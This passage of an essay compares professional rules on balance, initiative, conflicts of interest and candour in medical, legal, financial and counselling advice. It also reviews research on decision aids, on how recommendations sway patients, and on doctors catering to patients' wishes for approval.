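Designers of decision aids, the leaflets, videos and programs that set out options for patients, follow a stricter version of balance. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards, which a collaboration of researchers, clinicians and patients first published in 2006, require an aid to present the good and bad features of each option in equal detail. They also recommend giving the odds of both survival and death. This partly helps the surgeon who had to choose between "90% survive" and "10% die", who could present both in the same type size, though one would still come first. Another advantage of a printed aid is that its makers can't see who is reading it and so can't adjust it to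 please the reader.

### Initiative

A doctor following *Montgomery* must bring up a reasonable alternative even if the patient has never heard of it. Some legislatures have imposed the opposite duty for assisted dying. Under section 10 of New Zealand's *End of Life Choice Act 2019*, a health practitioner treating someone must not "initiate any discussion with the person that, in substance, is about assisted dying", or suggest it. The practitioner may discuss it once the patient asks. Breaking the rule is not a crime, but it can lead to disciplinary proceedings or a finding that the practitioner breached the national code of patients' rights.

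The argument for such a ban is that an option sounds different when a doctor raises it. A dying woman whose doctor mentions assisted dying may take it as a judgment on whether her life is worth prolonging. Angus Clarke objected to the offer of prenatal tests for a similar reason. A rule against professionals raising an option first addresses this objection by preventing the offer.

Waiting for patients to ask disadvantages those who don't know what to ask for. Kerr and Reed had already objected to informing patients only when they ask, because a patient "may not know that there is anything to ask about" and the most ignorant patients therefore learn the least. The Ministry of Health's *Review of the End of Life Choice Act 2019* (2024) found a similar problem in New Zealand. It judged the ban contrary to health consumers' rights and a significant barrier for some people, partly because the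 health system as a whole now provides very little information about assisted dying. More than 2,400 people requested an assisted death in the law's first three years, but nobody can count those who never heard of the option.

The ban has also had effects that its drafters are unlikely to have intended. News Wire's *Study of 46 New Zealanders who sought assisted dying* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the broadcaster RNZ, describes interviews led by Jessica Young of Victoria University of Wellington. People who ask for assisted dying first reach a call centre, and a clinical advisor then calls them back. According to Young, the service has read the law to mean that these advisors can't say why they are calling. One man thought the call was an offer of home care and turned it down. He died before the date of his assisted death. The study included only people who had reached the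 service, so it can't show how often the ban keeps people away altogether.

A member's bill, the New Zealand Parliament's draft *End of Life Choice Amendment Bill* (2025), would loosen the ban by letting practitioners raise assisted dying, but only as part of a discussion of the person's treatment and end-of-life options. The bill was not before the House in late November 2026, but in ACT New Zealand's *ACT commits to strengthening end-of-life choice*, its sponsors promise to pursue it in the new term. Critics quoted in Newstalk ZB's *Unequal palliative care access is harming end of life choices* want to keep the ban because of the imbalance of power between doctor and patient, and because an unprompted offer may discourage patients from looking for alternatives.

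Victoria, the first Australian state to legalise assisted dying, has gone further and voted to lift most of its own ban on raising the subject first, which opponents called the "gag clause". *Major step to remove GP ‘gag clause’* (Burge, 2025) reported that family doctors had lobbied for the change, and the Premier of Victoria (2025) presented it as removing barriers and bringing the state closer to its neighbours. *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025* (Aroozoo, Florence and colleagues, 2025), a briefing from the state's parliamentary library, explains that doctors and nurse practitioners may now raise assisted dying during a conversation about end-of-life care, but must take reasonable steps to ensure that the patient also knows about treatment and palliative care and the likely outcomes of each. In effect, Victoria has replaced a limit on who may raise the subject with a duty to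 inform patients of the alternatives, and the New Zealand bill moves in the same direction.

The government wanted every registered health practitioner to be able to raise assisted dying with patients, because it believed a dying patient should find "no wrong door", but the upper house narrowed the proposal. As finally amended, the Parliament of Victoria's *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) extends that freedom to registered nurses, psychologists and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health practitioners, and keeps the ban for everyone else. Michael O'Brien, an opposition member, thought it bizarre that "somebody looking at your teeth" might suggest an assisted death. Emma Vulin, who supported the bill, found it odd that any politician could raise the subject with a dying person while a podiatrist who had known her for years could not. Parliament passed the amendments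 on 18 November 2025, but they take effect only from April 2027. The old law applies until then, according to the Victorian Department of Health's *Health practitioners information on voluntary assisted dying*.

### Interest

Financial regulators are more concerned with an advisor's motives than with what the client hears. American brokers often earn commission on what they sell. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation Best Interest in 2019 and has applied it since June 2020. The rule requires a broker who makes a recommendation to an ordinary customer to act in that customer's best interest, "without placing the financial or other interest" of the broker ahead of it.

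More specific duties support this one. Brokers must understand the risks and costs of what they recommend and have a reasonable basis for thinking it suits each customer's finances and goals. Their firms must disclose conflicts of interest, limit the incentives that might tempt individual brokers, and abolish sales contests and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited period.

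Investment advisers, who charge for advice, owe a broader fiduciary duty, a duty of care and loyalty that covers the whole relationship, not only recommendations. The Supreme Court found the basis for it in the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). The firm had bought shares, recommended them to its subscribers, and sold its own holding once the price rose. The court read the Act as meant to eliminate or at least expose conflicts that might incline an adviser, "consciously or unconsciously", toward advice that was not disinterested. The word "unconsciously" is useful because an adviser can be sincere about a product and still be recommending it because of the commission.

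These rules don't limit how forcefully an adviser with no conflict of interest may press a client, and they do little to prevent catering. If a client wants to put his retirement savings into one fashionable company, a broker who recommends it would probably breach the duty of care. But Regulation Best Interest applies to recommendations, so it may not cover a broker who simply takes the order and praises the client's boldness. Advisers can also have a financial interest in pleasing clients, because those paid a percentage of a client's assets lose income when the client leaves. The phrase "or other interest" could perhaps cover this, but the detailed duties concern pay, products and sales targets.

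### Candour

Rule 2.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, which states adopt with small changes, covers the lawyer's role as advisor. Under Minnesota's version, published in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 2.1 Advisor*, a lawyer shall "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". According to the official commentary, which the North Dakota Courts also publish, legal advice often involves facts the client would rather not face, but lawyers should not be "deterred from giving candid advice by the prospect" that the client will find it "unpalatable".

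A lawyer who softens advice because the client may dislike it is catering. For example, a client who is furious with a former business partner may want to sue on a weak case. A lawyer who tells her the case is strong pleases her and earns two years of fees. Rule 2.1 requires the lawyer to tell her it is weak. She still decides whether to sue, and if she later receives a settlement offer, the model rules require the lawyer to respect her decision on it.

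The commentary does allow lawyers to consider the client's feelings. They may try to keep a client's spirits up, and they may word their advice "in as acceptable a form as honesty permits". So a lawyer may use a forecast of the client's reaction to choose the wording of the advice but not its substance. This line is sensible and much easier to apply than a requirement of neutral wording, but it leaves lawyers a fair amount of room to shape approval. A lawyer who wants a client to accept a settlement can describe it in appealing terms, and honesty rules out false statements more clearly than it rules out emphasis chosen to win the client's agreement.

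Other rules support the duty. Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025) says that lawyers must pass on material information even when the client doesn't want to hear it, and that they may delay it only in fairly uncommon circumstances. The model commentary gives the example of a client who would be likely to react imprudently if told immediately, and it forbids lawyers to withhold information for their own interest or convenience. Lawyers generally don't have to give advice until a client asks, but they may have to speak first if they know the client is planning something likely to have serious legal consequences. This possible duty to speak first is nearly the reverse of New Zealand's section 10.

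The duty is probably hard to enforce, because a client whose lawyer tells her what she wants to hear has no reason to complain, at least until she loses her case. Even then, the lawyer can attribute the loss to the judge instead of the advice.

### German pregnancy-conflict counselling

In Germany, abortion on request is unlawful but goes unpunished if a doctor performs it within twelve weeks of conception and the woman has attended counselling at a recognised centre at least three days before. Section 5 of the Pregnancy Conflict Act requires this counselling to be *ergebnisoffen*, or open in outcome. The counsellor must start from the woman's own responsibility and must not lecture or patronise her. The same section also says the counselling serves to protect unborn life. Section 219 of the Criminal Code more explicitly requires counsellors to be guided by the effort to encourage the woman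 to continue the pregnancy.

This can't be non-directiveness as genetic counsellors understand it, because the state has set a preferred outcome. Yet the law denies counsellors most ways of pressuring the woman. They can expect her to give her reasons but can't make her talk, and she can remain anonymous. They can ask her to come back for another conversation, but they can't withhold the certificate of attendance if the delay would make her miss the deadline. Unlike patients in the British Huntington's clinics, a woman at a German centre needs only that certificate, and her answers don't have to satisfy anyone.

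The combination goes back to a 1993 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court, which struck down an earlier abortion law. The court held that the constitution obliges the state to protect unborn life, but that in early pregnancy the state can do so effectively only by working with the mother, not against her. A woman who expects a verdict will say little about what is troubling her, so the counsellor will have nothing to help with. On this argument, openness is a means of protecting unborn life. The court also rejected counselling that only provides information, reasoning that it would abandon the woman. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson made the same complaint about genetic counselling.

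For some women, the two requirements are compatible. A student who wants the child but believes she would have to give up her degree may change her mind when she hears about childcare and financial support, which serves both the law's purpose and her own. The requirements are harder to reconcile when a woman has already decided, because section 219 requires the counsellor to encourage her to continue the pregnancy and section 5 forbids pressing her. The counsellor can probably satisfy both by describing the available help, asking whether any of it would make a difference, and accepting her answer rather than asking repeatedly.

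The openness has a practical effect, because a certificate opens the way to an abortion whatever the counsellor hoped for. For that reason, the Catholic Church in Germany withdrew its centres from issuing certificates around the year 2000, on instructions from Pope John Paul II. But the conversation is still not even-handed. The law directs counsellors toward help for women who continue the pregnancy, and it requires that the woman be aware of the unborn child's own right to life. This slant is at least public, unlike that of a doctor who leaves out a risk. A woman who knows the statute can allow for it, though most people who come for a certificate have presumably not read it.

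German law also has a rule against conflicts of interest. The doctor who performs the abortion may not be the counsellor, and a centre loses its eligibility if its ties to a clinic could give it a financial stake in abortions. The law has no comparable clause for centres with a moral or religious stake in the opposite decision, and such a clause would be hard to reconcile with the purpose the law assigns to the counselling.

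### Which rules reach catering

Joan, who has a bad knee and wants an operation, is a useful test of these rules. An advisor who wants to please her could satisfy a balance rule by describing surgery and exercises in equal detail, including the stiffness, and then tell her that surgery sounds right for her. An initiative rule wouldn't prevent this, since Joan raised the operation herself, and it might even excuse the advisor from mentioning the exercises. The advisor earns nothing from either choice, so there is no financial conflict to disclose. The advisor thinks Joan should wait but tells her to go ahead because she will like that answer, and only a candour rule directly addresses this.

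The other rules can still cover some catering. If the advisor has to be balanced, Joan will at least have heard about the stiffness, and an interest rule may apply where keeping a client happy brings in money. A candour rule alone, however, can allow pushing. A surgeon who believes that Joan should wait can be candid with her and still frighten her, hurry her and book the physiotherapist without asking. A profession that wants to prevent both pushing and catering therefore needs a candour rule as well as a rule on balance and pressure like the GMC's.

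| Kind of rule | What it prevents | Does it stop pushing? | Does it stop catering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | Leaving out or slanting risks and alternatives; the GMC's version also forbids pressure | Largely | Only when the advisor caters by omission |
| Initiative | Raising a sensitive option before the client does | Only toward that option, and only at the start | No; it can make a welcome silence compulsory |
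| Interest | Putting the advisor's own gain ahead of the client's | Only when the advisor pushes for gain | Only when pleasing the client pays or the resulting recommendation is plainly unsuitable |
| Candour | Withholding or softening an honest judgment because the client will dislike it | No | Yes, this is its direct target |

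## Do balanced information and restrained recommendations improve decisions?

Joan could get excellent advice, choose the operation for good reasons, and still end up with a stiff knee, so researchers can't judge advice just by one patient's outcome. They usually measure what people know about their options, whether the option they choose fits what matters to them, and whether they regret it later. Sometimes they also measure people's health.

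Each measure can mislead. Joan might learn the odds for surgery and exercises perfectly and then copy her friend. If nobody tells her about the exercises, she may never regret not trying them. Average health is a good measure when one treatment is better for nearly everyone, but Joan's decision is preference-sensitive, meaning the best option depends on her values as well as the facts. If she puts up with more months of pain to protect her ability to kneel, she will do worse on a pain score but may still have chosen well. For decisions like hers, the match between values and choice is the most useful measure, but also the hardest to take, because the researcher has to find out what each person values and work out which option fits.

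### What decision aids achieve

The best evidence on balanced information comes from trials of decision aids. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, combined the results of 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Their review, for the medical research organisation Cochrane, covers 71 decisions, and nine trials were about joint replacement. In each trial, some people received a decision aid and others received usual care, which could be general information, material on another topic, or nothing.

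Decision aids teach people about their options. People who used one scored 11.9 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They felt better informed and clearer about their own values, and they were 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. Stacey and colleagues rated the evidence for all these effects as high-certainty.

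Decision aids probably also help people choose what suits them. The review reports a risk ratio (RR) of 1.75 for making a choice that matches one's informed values. A risk ratio is the share of people with a certain result, good or bad, in one group divided by the share in the other. If, for example, 40 in 100 people made a well-matched choice under usual care, an RR of 1.75 would mean that 70 in 100 did so with a decision aid. The margin of error runs from 1.44 to 2.13, so the benefit would be worthwhile even at the low end.

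The certainty for this result is only moderate because few of the studies measured it, according to Cochrane's public summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*. Only 21 of the 209 trials did, with 9,377 participants. If researchers tended to measure the match when they had an especially good aid to test, the pooled figure would be too high.

The results on regret are harder to interpret. In 22 trials, people who used an aid regretted their decisions about as much as those who did not. Cochrane finds this reassuring because learning about the alternatives didn't leave people unhappy with their choice. But if aids lead to better choices, we might hope for less regret. Aids may help some people choose better while teaching others enough about the rejected option to make them wonder about it, and these effects may cancel out.

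Nobody knows whether the better-matched choices lead to better lives. Jordan (2024), in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare?*, notes that no study measured health outcomes linked to people's preferences. For Joan, that would be whether she can kneel in her garden two years later. Jordan also finds too little evidence to tell whether people stick with the option they choose. An earlier edition of the Cochrane review found that decision aids made no apparent difference to anxiety or general health.

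In the same earlier edition, men who used a decision aid were 12% less likely to choose a blood test for prostate cancer, while people with diabetes who used one were 65% more likely to start a new medicine, although the diabetes figure comes from only 447 people. So decision aids don't consistently steer people toward treatment or away from it. These results don't show that each aid is balanced, since one could lean against testing and another toward medicine.

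Decision aids also add little time to consultations, which is relevant to the complaint in the *Montgomery* case that consultations are too short for a full discussion. Consultations were no longer than usual when patients used an aid beforehand, and a minute and a half longer when they used it with the clinician.

Stacey and colleagues found that 34 of the trials had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and most did not report clearly whether participants and staff knew who was getting the aid. A woman who knows she has received extra help may say she feels better informed because she thinks she ought to. A test of her knowledge is less prone to this problem.

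None of these comparisons shows whether a doctor should hold back a recommendation. Decision aids are meant to supplement a consultation, so a patient who has studied one at home may still hear the doctor's opinion the next day.

### What a recommendation does to a choice

Early prostate cancer is a standard example of a preference-sensitive decision. Surgery and radiation can cause erectile dysfunction and urinary problems. The alternative is active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the tumour but don't treat it for now, and some men find that hard to live with.

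Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017), in *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*, followed 257 men with early prostate cancer at four US veterans' hospitals. Each man received a decision aid and then, before learning whether he had cancer, said which treatments he thought he might have. The researchers recorded the men's later appointments with urologists and checked which treatment each man received. They could establish the treatment for 216 men, and left out five who had something other than surgery, radiation or surveillance.

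Of the 118 men whose urologist recommended active treatment (surgery or radiation), 97 had it. Of the 37 whose urologist recommended surveillance, 2 had active treatment. When the urologist was neutral, 14 of 56 had active treatment. The men's initial preferences predicted neither what the urologist recommended nor which treatment they got. Urologists recommended surveillance to 2 of the 41 men who had initially leaned toward it.

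These figures may overstate the recommendation's effect. A urologist who sees a more dangerous tumour will tend to recommend surgery, and the patient may want surgery for the same reason. Scherr and colleagues adjusted for each patient's age and tumour grade, and the recommendation still predicted his treatment. But they lacked some other medical details that could have influenced both doctor and patient.

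A man may also reasonably change his mind when he learns that he has cancer, so a preference stated before the diagnosis may be a poor guide to what he wants afterwards. The researchers partly anticipated this problem and also measured how interested each man was in sex and how anxious he was about cancer. Both should matter to the choice and are less likely to change after a diagnosis, but neither predicted his treatment.

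The men in this study had all received the kind of balanced information that had good results in the Cochrane review, and most of the urologists explained all three options thoroughly. The study had no comparison group without a decision aid, so it can't show whether the aids improved the men's choices. It does suggest that a recommendation can dominate the decision even when patients have good information.

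Experiments can show more directly that a recommendation causes people to change their choice. In one, researchers asked 102 inpatients with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis to imagine choosing between two drugs. After each patient stated a preference, the researchers presented a fictitious clinician's recommendation for the other drug. About 48% of the patients with schizophrenia and 26% of those with multiple sclerosis switched to the recommended drug. A few might have switched without any advice. Those who followed the advice were less satisfied with their decision than those who didn't, which one would not expect if the advice had simply helped them see what was best.

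In *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues (2020) asked 201 people, nearly all of them university students, to imagine an injury similar to Joan's, a torn knee ligament for which surgery and physiotherapy work about equally well. A doctor in a video explained both treatments, said the choice should depend entirely on the participant's own preference, and then recommended one, chosen at random. On a scale from 1 (surgery) to 7 (physiotherapy), participants averaged 3.5 after hearing surgery recommended and 5.6 after hearing physiotherapy recommended. The groups had not differed beforehand. A recommendation can therefore sway people even when they have just been told to follow their own preference.

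A recommendation can influence people even when one option is obviously better for their health. Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Physicians’ Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, gave 102 volunteers such scenarios, in which the doctor recommended the healthier option, recommended the worse one, or made no recommendation. What the doctor recommended significantly affected what the volunteers chose.

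Hints also seem to sway people, though less strongly. Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues (2021), in *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*, showed 684 people in the Netherlands a video of a doctor describing two treatments. In some versions the doctor added that he had "very good experiences" with one of them and that patients generally did well on it. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a firm preference for that treatment, the remark lowered the average from 5.3 to 4.7. Participants who expected a doctor's preference to influence them a lot leaned no further toward the treatment he favored than those who expected little influence, so people may not be good at predicting how much a hint will sway them.

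Participants in these experiments only imagined the choice, so they had nothing to lose by agreeing. Real patients might resist more because they will undergo the treatment, or less because they are frightened. Scherr and colleagues studied real decisions but could not assign recommendations at random. The two kinds of study have different weaknesses but found effects in the same direction, so the effect is very probably real, although its size in ordinary clinics is uncertain.

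A doctor's recommendation may also differ from what the doctor would choose as a patient. In *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) asked some US primary care doctors which of two treatments they would choose for themselves, and others which they would recommend. One treatment offered a better chance of survival, while the other had a higher death rate but avoided some unpleasant side effects. For colon cancer, 37.8% chose the option with the higher death rate for themselves, but only 24.5% recommended it. For avian flu, the figures were 62.9% and 48.5%.

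This doesn't show that the recommendations were worse. Doctors may think they have no right to gamble with somebody else's life, or they may fear blame if a patient dies. But "What would you do?" and "What do you recommend?" are evidently different questions, so Joan might learn something from asking both.

### Do patients defer for good reasons?

It often makes sense to defer to someone who knows more, so patients who follow a doctor's recommendation have not necessarily had their values overridden. The men in the prostate study had good reason to listen to a urologist who had seen their test results. When the study ended in 2012, guidelines from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network did not list surveillance as an option for men with higher-grade tumours who could expect to live more than ten years. The research on survival was divided. One large trial found that surgery reduced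 deaths by 11 percentage points compared with watchful waiting, which differs from active surveillance, while another trial found no survival benefit from active treatment.

Many patients also want to know what the doctor thinks. *Patient and physician views of shared decision making in cancer* (Tamirisa, Goodwin and colleagues, 2017) found in interviews that most patients wanted a recommendation, including what the doctor would choose for a family member. Most of the doctors were ambivalent about giving one or opposed to it. In the experiment by Pieterse and colleagues, 88% of the 684 participants said that a doctor's preference would influence them at least somewhat, and 81% said that they would appreciate this. *Navigating Treatment Selection in Acute Severe Ulcerative Colitis* reports that people with severe colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, found a list of options without guidance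 "disconcerting", and one pointed out that they "didn't go to med school".

But not everyone wants a recommendation, and people may want one less when the decision is about someone's death. ABC News' *End-of-Life Advice Not Always Welcome* describes a study in which people making decisions for critically ill patients watched two videos about whether to withdraw life support. In one, the doctor told the family that only they knew what the patient would want. In the other, the doctor said that the patient probably wouldn't want further attempts to keep them alive. The first approach appealed to 42% of viewers and the second to 56%, so a doctor who used either one with everyone would disappoint many families.

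Patients can want a recommendation without wanting the doctor to decide. *A Survey Study of Patient‐Physician Communication and Treatment Decision‐Making Preference* found that, at the start of treatment, people with the blood cancer myeloma most often wanted to decide together with their doctor (44.5%). Another 27.7% wanted the doctor to have the final say after considering the patient's thoughts. In practice, patients most often left the whole decision to the doctor (33.2%).

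A 2024 study by Christopher Saigal and colleagues, described in Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions*, gives some support to the case for sensible deference. The researchers used answers from a decision aid to sort 250 men with prostate cancer into three groups. One group cared most about recovering quickly, another cared more about living longer, and the third had more balanced priorities. Only the doctor's recommendation was associated with whether a man had active treatment; his group was not. But the men were satisfied and felt little conflict about their decisions. The researchers suggest that the doctors may already have considered what their patients wanted.

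The statistics alone don't rule this out. Suppose a doctor asks a man what he cares about and bases the recommendation on his answer. In an analysis that includes both the man's values and the recommendation, his values may seem to have no effect because they acted through the recommendation. Scherr and colleagues tested whether the men's preferences predicted what the urologists recommended and found no link.

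The high satisfaction is weak evidence that the doctors took account of patients' values, because patients can apparently be content with a consultation whether or not the doctor has influenced their choice. When the doctor in the Dutch videos revealed his preference, viewers leaned toward it but were equally satisfied and trusted him just as much. The British study of genetic counselling by Michie and colleagues also found no link between directive remarks and satisfaction.

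The strongest evidence against the deference reading is that the urologists seldom asked patients how important sex was to them. In the appointments that Scherr and colleagues recorded, the urologists asked this in only 12% of cases, though they asked about sexual function or activity in 67%. Most of the urologists were still in training, so senior ones might do better. Yet a patient may have lost his say even before the appointment. *In Absentia*, a study of hospital meetings about cancer patients, found that doctors mostly based their recommendations on medical information and mostly disregarded patients' preferences when somebody mentioned them. Many cases seemed to allow several treatments, but the doctors almost always wrote down just one.

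So patients have good reason to defer to doctors about the medicine, but they often defer about their own values as well. This may do little harm if the doctor has asked what matters to them. Otherwise, they may assume that the recommendation accounts for things the doctor never learned. One of the few exceptions in the prostate study was a man who chose surveillance against his urologist's advice because he could "not afford to miss work right now".

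The obvious remedy is for doctors to ask what matters to patients before recommending a treatment. Pieterse and colleagues think a recommendation fits well into a shared decision if it doesn't come too early and takes the patient's considerations into account. Meinhardt and colleagues go further and suggest that doctors could wait until they know which treatment the patient prefers before deciding whether to recommend anything.

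The second suggestion would reduce pushing but make catering easier. In the knee experiment, participants became more certain and more satisfied when the recommendation agreed with their earlier attitude. A doctor who gave an opinion only in those cases would have happier patients, but would tell Joan nothing if he thought she should wait. It seems safer to ask her what she cares about, such as pain and kneeling, than which treatment she is leaning toward, and then to give the recommendation whether or not she is likely to agree with it.

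*The views of women and their physicians on decision-making* reports interviews about treatment for urinary incontinence, in which doctors asked women which option they preferred but hardly ever asked why, mostly because the women volunteered their reasons. The more the doctors preferred an option themselves, the harder they tried to steer a patient toward it, sometimes just because they liked performing the procedure.

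### Has anyone compared directive with non-directive advice?

A proper test of non-directiveness would randomly assign clients to counsellors who either withhold their opinion or recommend an option, then measure which group's choices better fit their values. No trial of genetic counselling appears to have done this. Several trials in other areas of medicine have compared similar styles but measured other outcomes.

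In the study closest in design, *Effect of a general practitioner's consulting style on patients' satisfaction* (1990), one doctor in inner London saw 359 patients and used either a directing or a sharing style, chosen at random, to discuss treatment and prognosis. Patients were more satisfied with the directing style. Among those with physical problems, 34% rated the doctor's explanation as excellent when the style was directing, compared with 15% when it was sharing. The styles did not differ significantly in longer consultations, when the main treatment was advice, or for psychological and chronic problems. Such consultations are more like genetic counselling than a prescription for a sore throat is. The trial measured only what patients thought of the consultation, so it can't show which style led to better decisions.

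In a more recent experiment, *Dual attitudes toward doctors*, participants were considerably more satisfied with shared decisions than with decisions the doctor made alone. This may not conflict with the earlier result, because a doctor who directs a patient can still explain the reasons, and patients' expectations have probably changed since 1990. Both studies measured approval rather than the quality of the decisions.

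*Why is announcement training more effective than conversation training* (Malo, Hall and colleagues, 2018) discusses a trial at 30 clinics in North Carolina that offered vaccines against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Researchers trained doctors and nurses at some clinics to announce that a child was due for the vaccine, and those at others to open a conversation about it. Announcement training raised vaccination by 5% compared with no training, while conversation training made no significant difference.

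That is a good argument for announcements if the aim is to vaccinate more children, and national guidelines recommend the vaccine for everyone of that age. It doesn't apply to deciding whether to have a predictive test for Huntington's disease, where testing more people would be neither a success nor a failure. The trial did not measure whether parents' choices fitted their values, so even for vaccines it can't show which style informed parents better.

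Research on counselling has similar gaps. *Counselling about the Risk of Preterm Delivery*, a review of studies with parents whose baby may arrive very early, lists only one study that called its counselling "nondirective". The studies most often measured parents' recall, anxiety and satisfaction. The Dutch video experiment made nearly the right comparison, between a neutral doctor and one who revealed a preference. But viewers had only a few minutes, and the video stopped before the doctor had asked what mattered to the patient.

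We can't assume that the good results for decision aids apply to counselling. An aid gives everybody the same text, which its writers can revise until it is balanced, while a counsellor responds to a particular client and may reveal an opinion through a pause or a choice of example. Decision aids also help people work out what matters to them, which is closer to Kessler's active version of non-directiveness than to only giving the facts. The benefits in the Cochrane review may depend on that help as well as on the balanced facts.

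Researchers running the missing trial would need to record the sessions as well as assign the styles. The counsellors in the study by Michie and colleagues often made directive remarks, so the researchers might otherwise be comparing two directive styles.

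## What happens when human advisors are rewarded for approval?

Satisfaction with advice is poor evidence that the advice was good, but many advisors' income partly depends on it. American health plans use satisfaction surveys to evaluate doctors and set some of their pay, and financial advisors lose income when unhappy clients leave.

### Prescribing what the parent seems to want

Antibiotics for coughs and colds are a useful test case. Viruses cause most of these infections, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Each unnecessary course risks side effects and helps bacteria become resistant. Unlike Joan's values, a parent's wish for an antibiotic doesn't make it a better choice for a child with a virus.

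*The relationship between perceived parental expectations and pediatrician antimicrobial prescribing behavior* (Mangione-Smith et al., 1999) surveyed 306 parents before and after they took a sick child to one of ten doctors, and surveyed the doctors after each visit. When the doctors presumed that an infection was viral, they prescribed antibiotics 62% of the time if they thought the parent wanted them and 7% of the time if they did not. Parents' actual expectations before the visit did not predict whether the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Parents who expected an antibiotic and left without one were no less satisfied. Satisfaction fell only when the doctor did not communicate as parents had expected.

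These doctors seem to have catered to wishes they had partly imagined, and it didn't make the parents any happier. They also diagnosed a bacterial infection in 70% of cases where they thought the parent wanted antibiotics, compared with 31% of other cases. Some may have chosen the diagnosis to justify the prescription. Others may have let the parent's supposed wish influence how they read an ambiguous ear or throat. Those doctors would have believed their own advice, so they would not have felt they were breaking a rule of candour.

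The study was small, and it asked doctors about the parents' wishes only after the visit, so a doctor who had just written a doubtful prescription might have remembered the parent as more insistent than she was. But larger studies also find that doctors misjudge these wishes. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, which followed patients with acute coughs in several countries, found that the odds of a prescription were about 12 times higher when the clinician thought the patient wanted one, but only about twice as high when the patient actually hoped for or expected one. Clinicians' judgments of whether each patient had left satisfied also hardly matched the patients' own answers after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.04).

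Parents' actual wishes can matter too. In the Italian study *Why do paediatricians prescribe antibiotics?*, paediatricians were much more likely to prescribe an antibiotic when parents thought their child needed one. But the paediatricians wrongly believed that parents wanted antibiotics in 24% of cases, and missed a real expectation in 10.5%.

*Why Do Physicians Prescribe Antibiotics?*, a review of European research, reports that many doctors felt refusing to prescribe antibiotics damaged their relationship with the patient. Some in Romania and Italy felt more pressure because patients could easily switch to another doctor. In other studies, doctors denied that such pressure influenced them, but they may not have recognized its influence.

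### What patients' ratings reward

Online medical services ask patients to rate the doctor straight after the visit, so their ratings show more directly which decisions patients approve of. Kathryn Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic studied 8,437 video or phone visits for respiratory infections, with 85 doctors. Two thirds of the visits ended with an antibiotic, 15% with another drug and 18% with no prescription, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Healthcare Dive reports that 91% of patients who received an antibiotic gave the highest rating, compared with 86% of those given another drug and 72% of those given no prescription.

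Some of this gap may have nothing to do with catering, because patients who felt worse may have been more likely to get an antibiotic and more grateful for help. Patients also seem to have wanted to leave with something, since a drug that eases symptoms pleased them nearly as much (86%) as an antibiotic.

A later study, *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024), covers 47,695 rated visits for colds and bronchitis. The service trains its doctors and nurse practitioners to prescribe antibiotics carefully and to explain why a patient doesn't need one, and only 14.8% of the visits ended with an antibiotic. Of the patients who got one, 97.7% gave five stars, compared with 92.4% of those who got no prescription. That gap is about 5 percentage points, compared with 19 in the Cleveland study. Training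 may not explain all of the difference, because the two studies covered different illnesses and years.

Kambam and colleagues doubt that such a small gap is meaningful, but it may matter more to the doctors than to the patients. When 95% of all visits earn five stars, a service that ranks its doctors by rating is ranking them on small differences. One-star ratings were also more common among patients who left without a prescription (2.4%) than among those who got an antibiotic (0.1%).

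Doctors can earn approval honestly. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) describes a study of children's online visits in which paediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors and still had 50% higher odds of a five-star rating. A summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians recommends offering parents a contingency plan, such that the child may get an antibiotic later if she doesn't improve. But such conversations take time. I.M. Matters' *Shorter telemedicine visits for respiratory tract infections associated with antibiotic prescribing* (2018) reports that visits were longer when doctors prescribed a non-antibiotic drug than when they prescribed an antibiotic. Doctors in a hurry therefore have a reason to prescribe antibiotics even if they don't care about ratings.

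### Are satisfied patients worse off?

The most widely quoted evidence against rewarding approval is much weaker than the prescribing studies. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults. Each person answered five questions about their care in one year, four of them about how well doctors communicated. The study then looked at their spending and hospital use in the following year, and tracked deaths among 36,428 of them for an average of 3.9 years.

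Fenton and colleagues found that the most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and had a 26% higher risk of death. They suggest that doctors may please patients by granting requests for tests and drugs of little value, some of which are harmful. They cite earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order unnecessary scans for back pain.

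The study was observational, so something else could explain both the patients' satisfaction and their deaths. Illness is the obvious candidate, because very sick people see their doctors more often and may be grateful for the attention. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for many measures of health, and when they left out patients in poor health with several chronic diseases, the difference in mortality rose to 44%. But a survey can miss a good deal of illness, and Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, argued that the result might be spurious. The two middle groups also had about the same risk of death as the least satisfied group, whereas one might expect the risk to rise steadily with satisfaction if pleasing patients harmed them.

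A reanalysis of the same data strengthens the objection. *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* found that satisfaction was associated with deaths that good medical care could not have prevented, but not with preventable deaths. Of the five survey questions, only the one about whether doctors spent enough time with the patient was associated with mortality on its own. Both findings are consistent with dying patients getting more of their doctors' time. More than half of the respondents also moved to a different satisfaction group within a year, so a single survey is weak evidence about the care someone received over four years.

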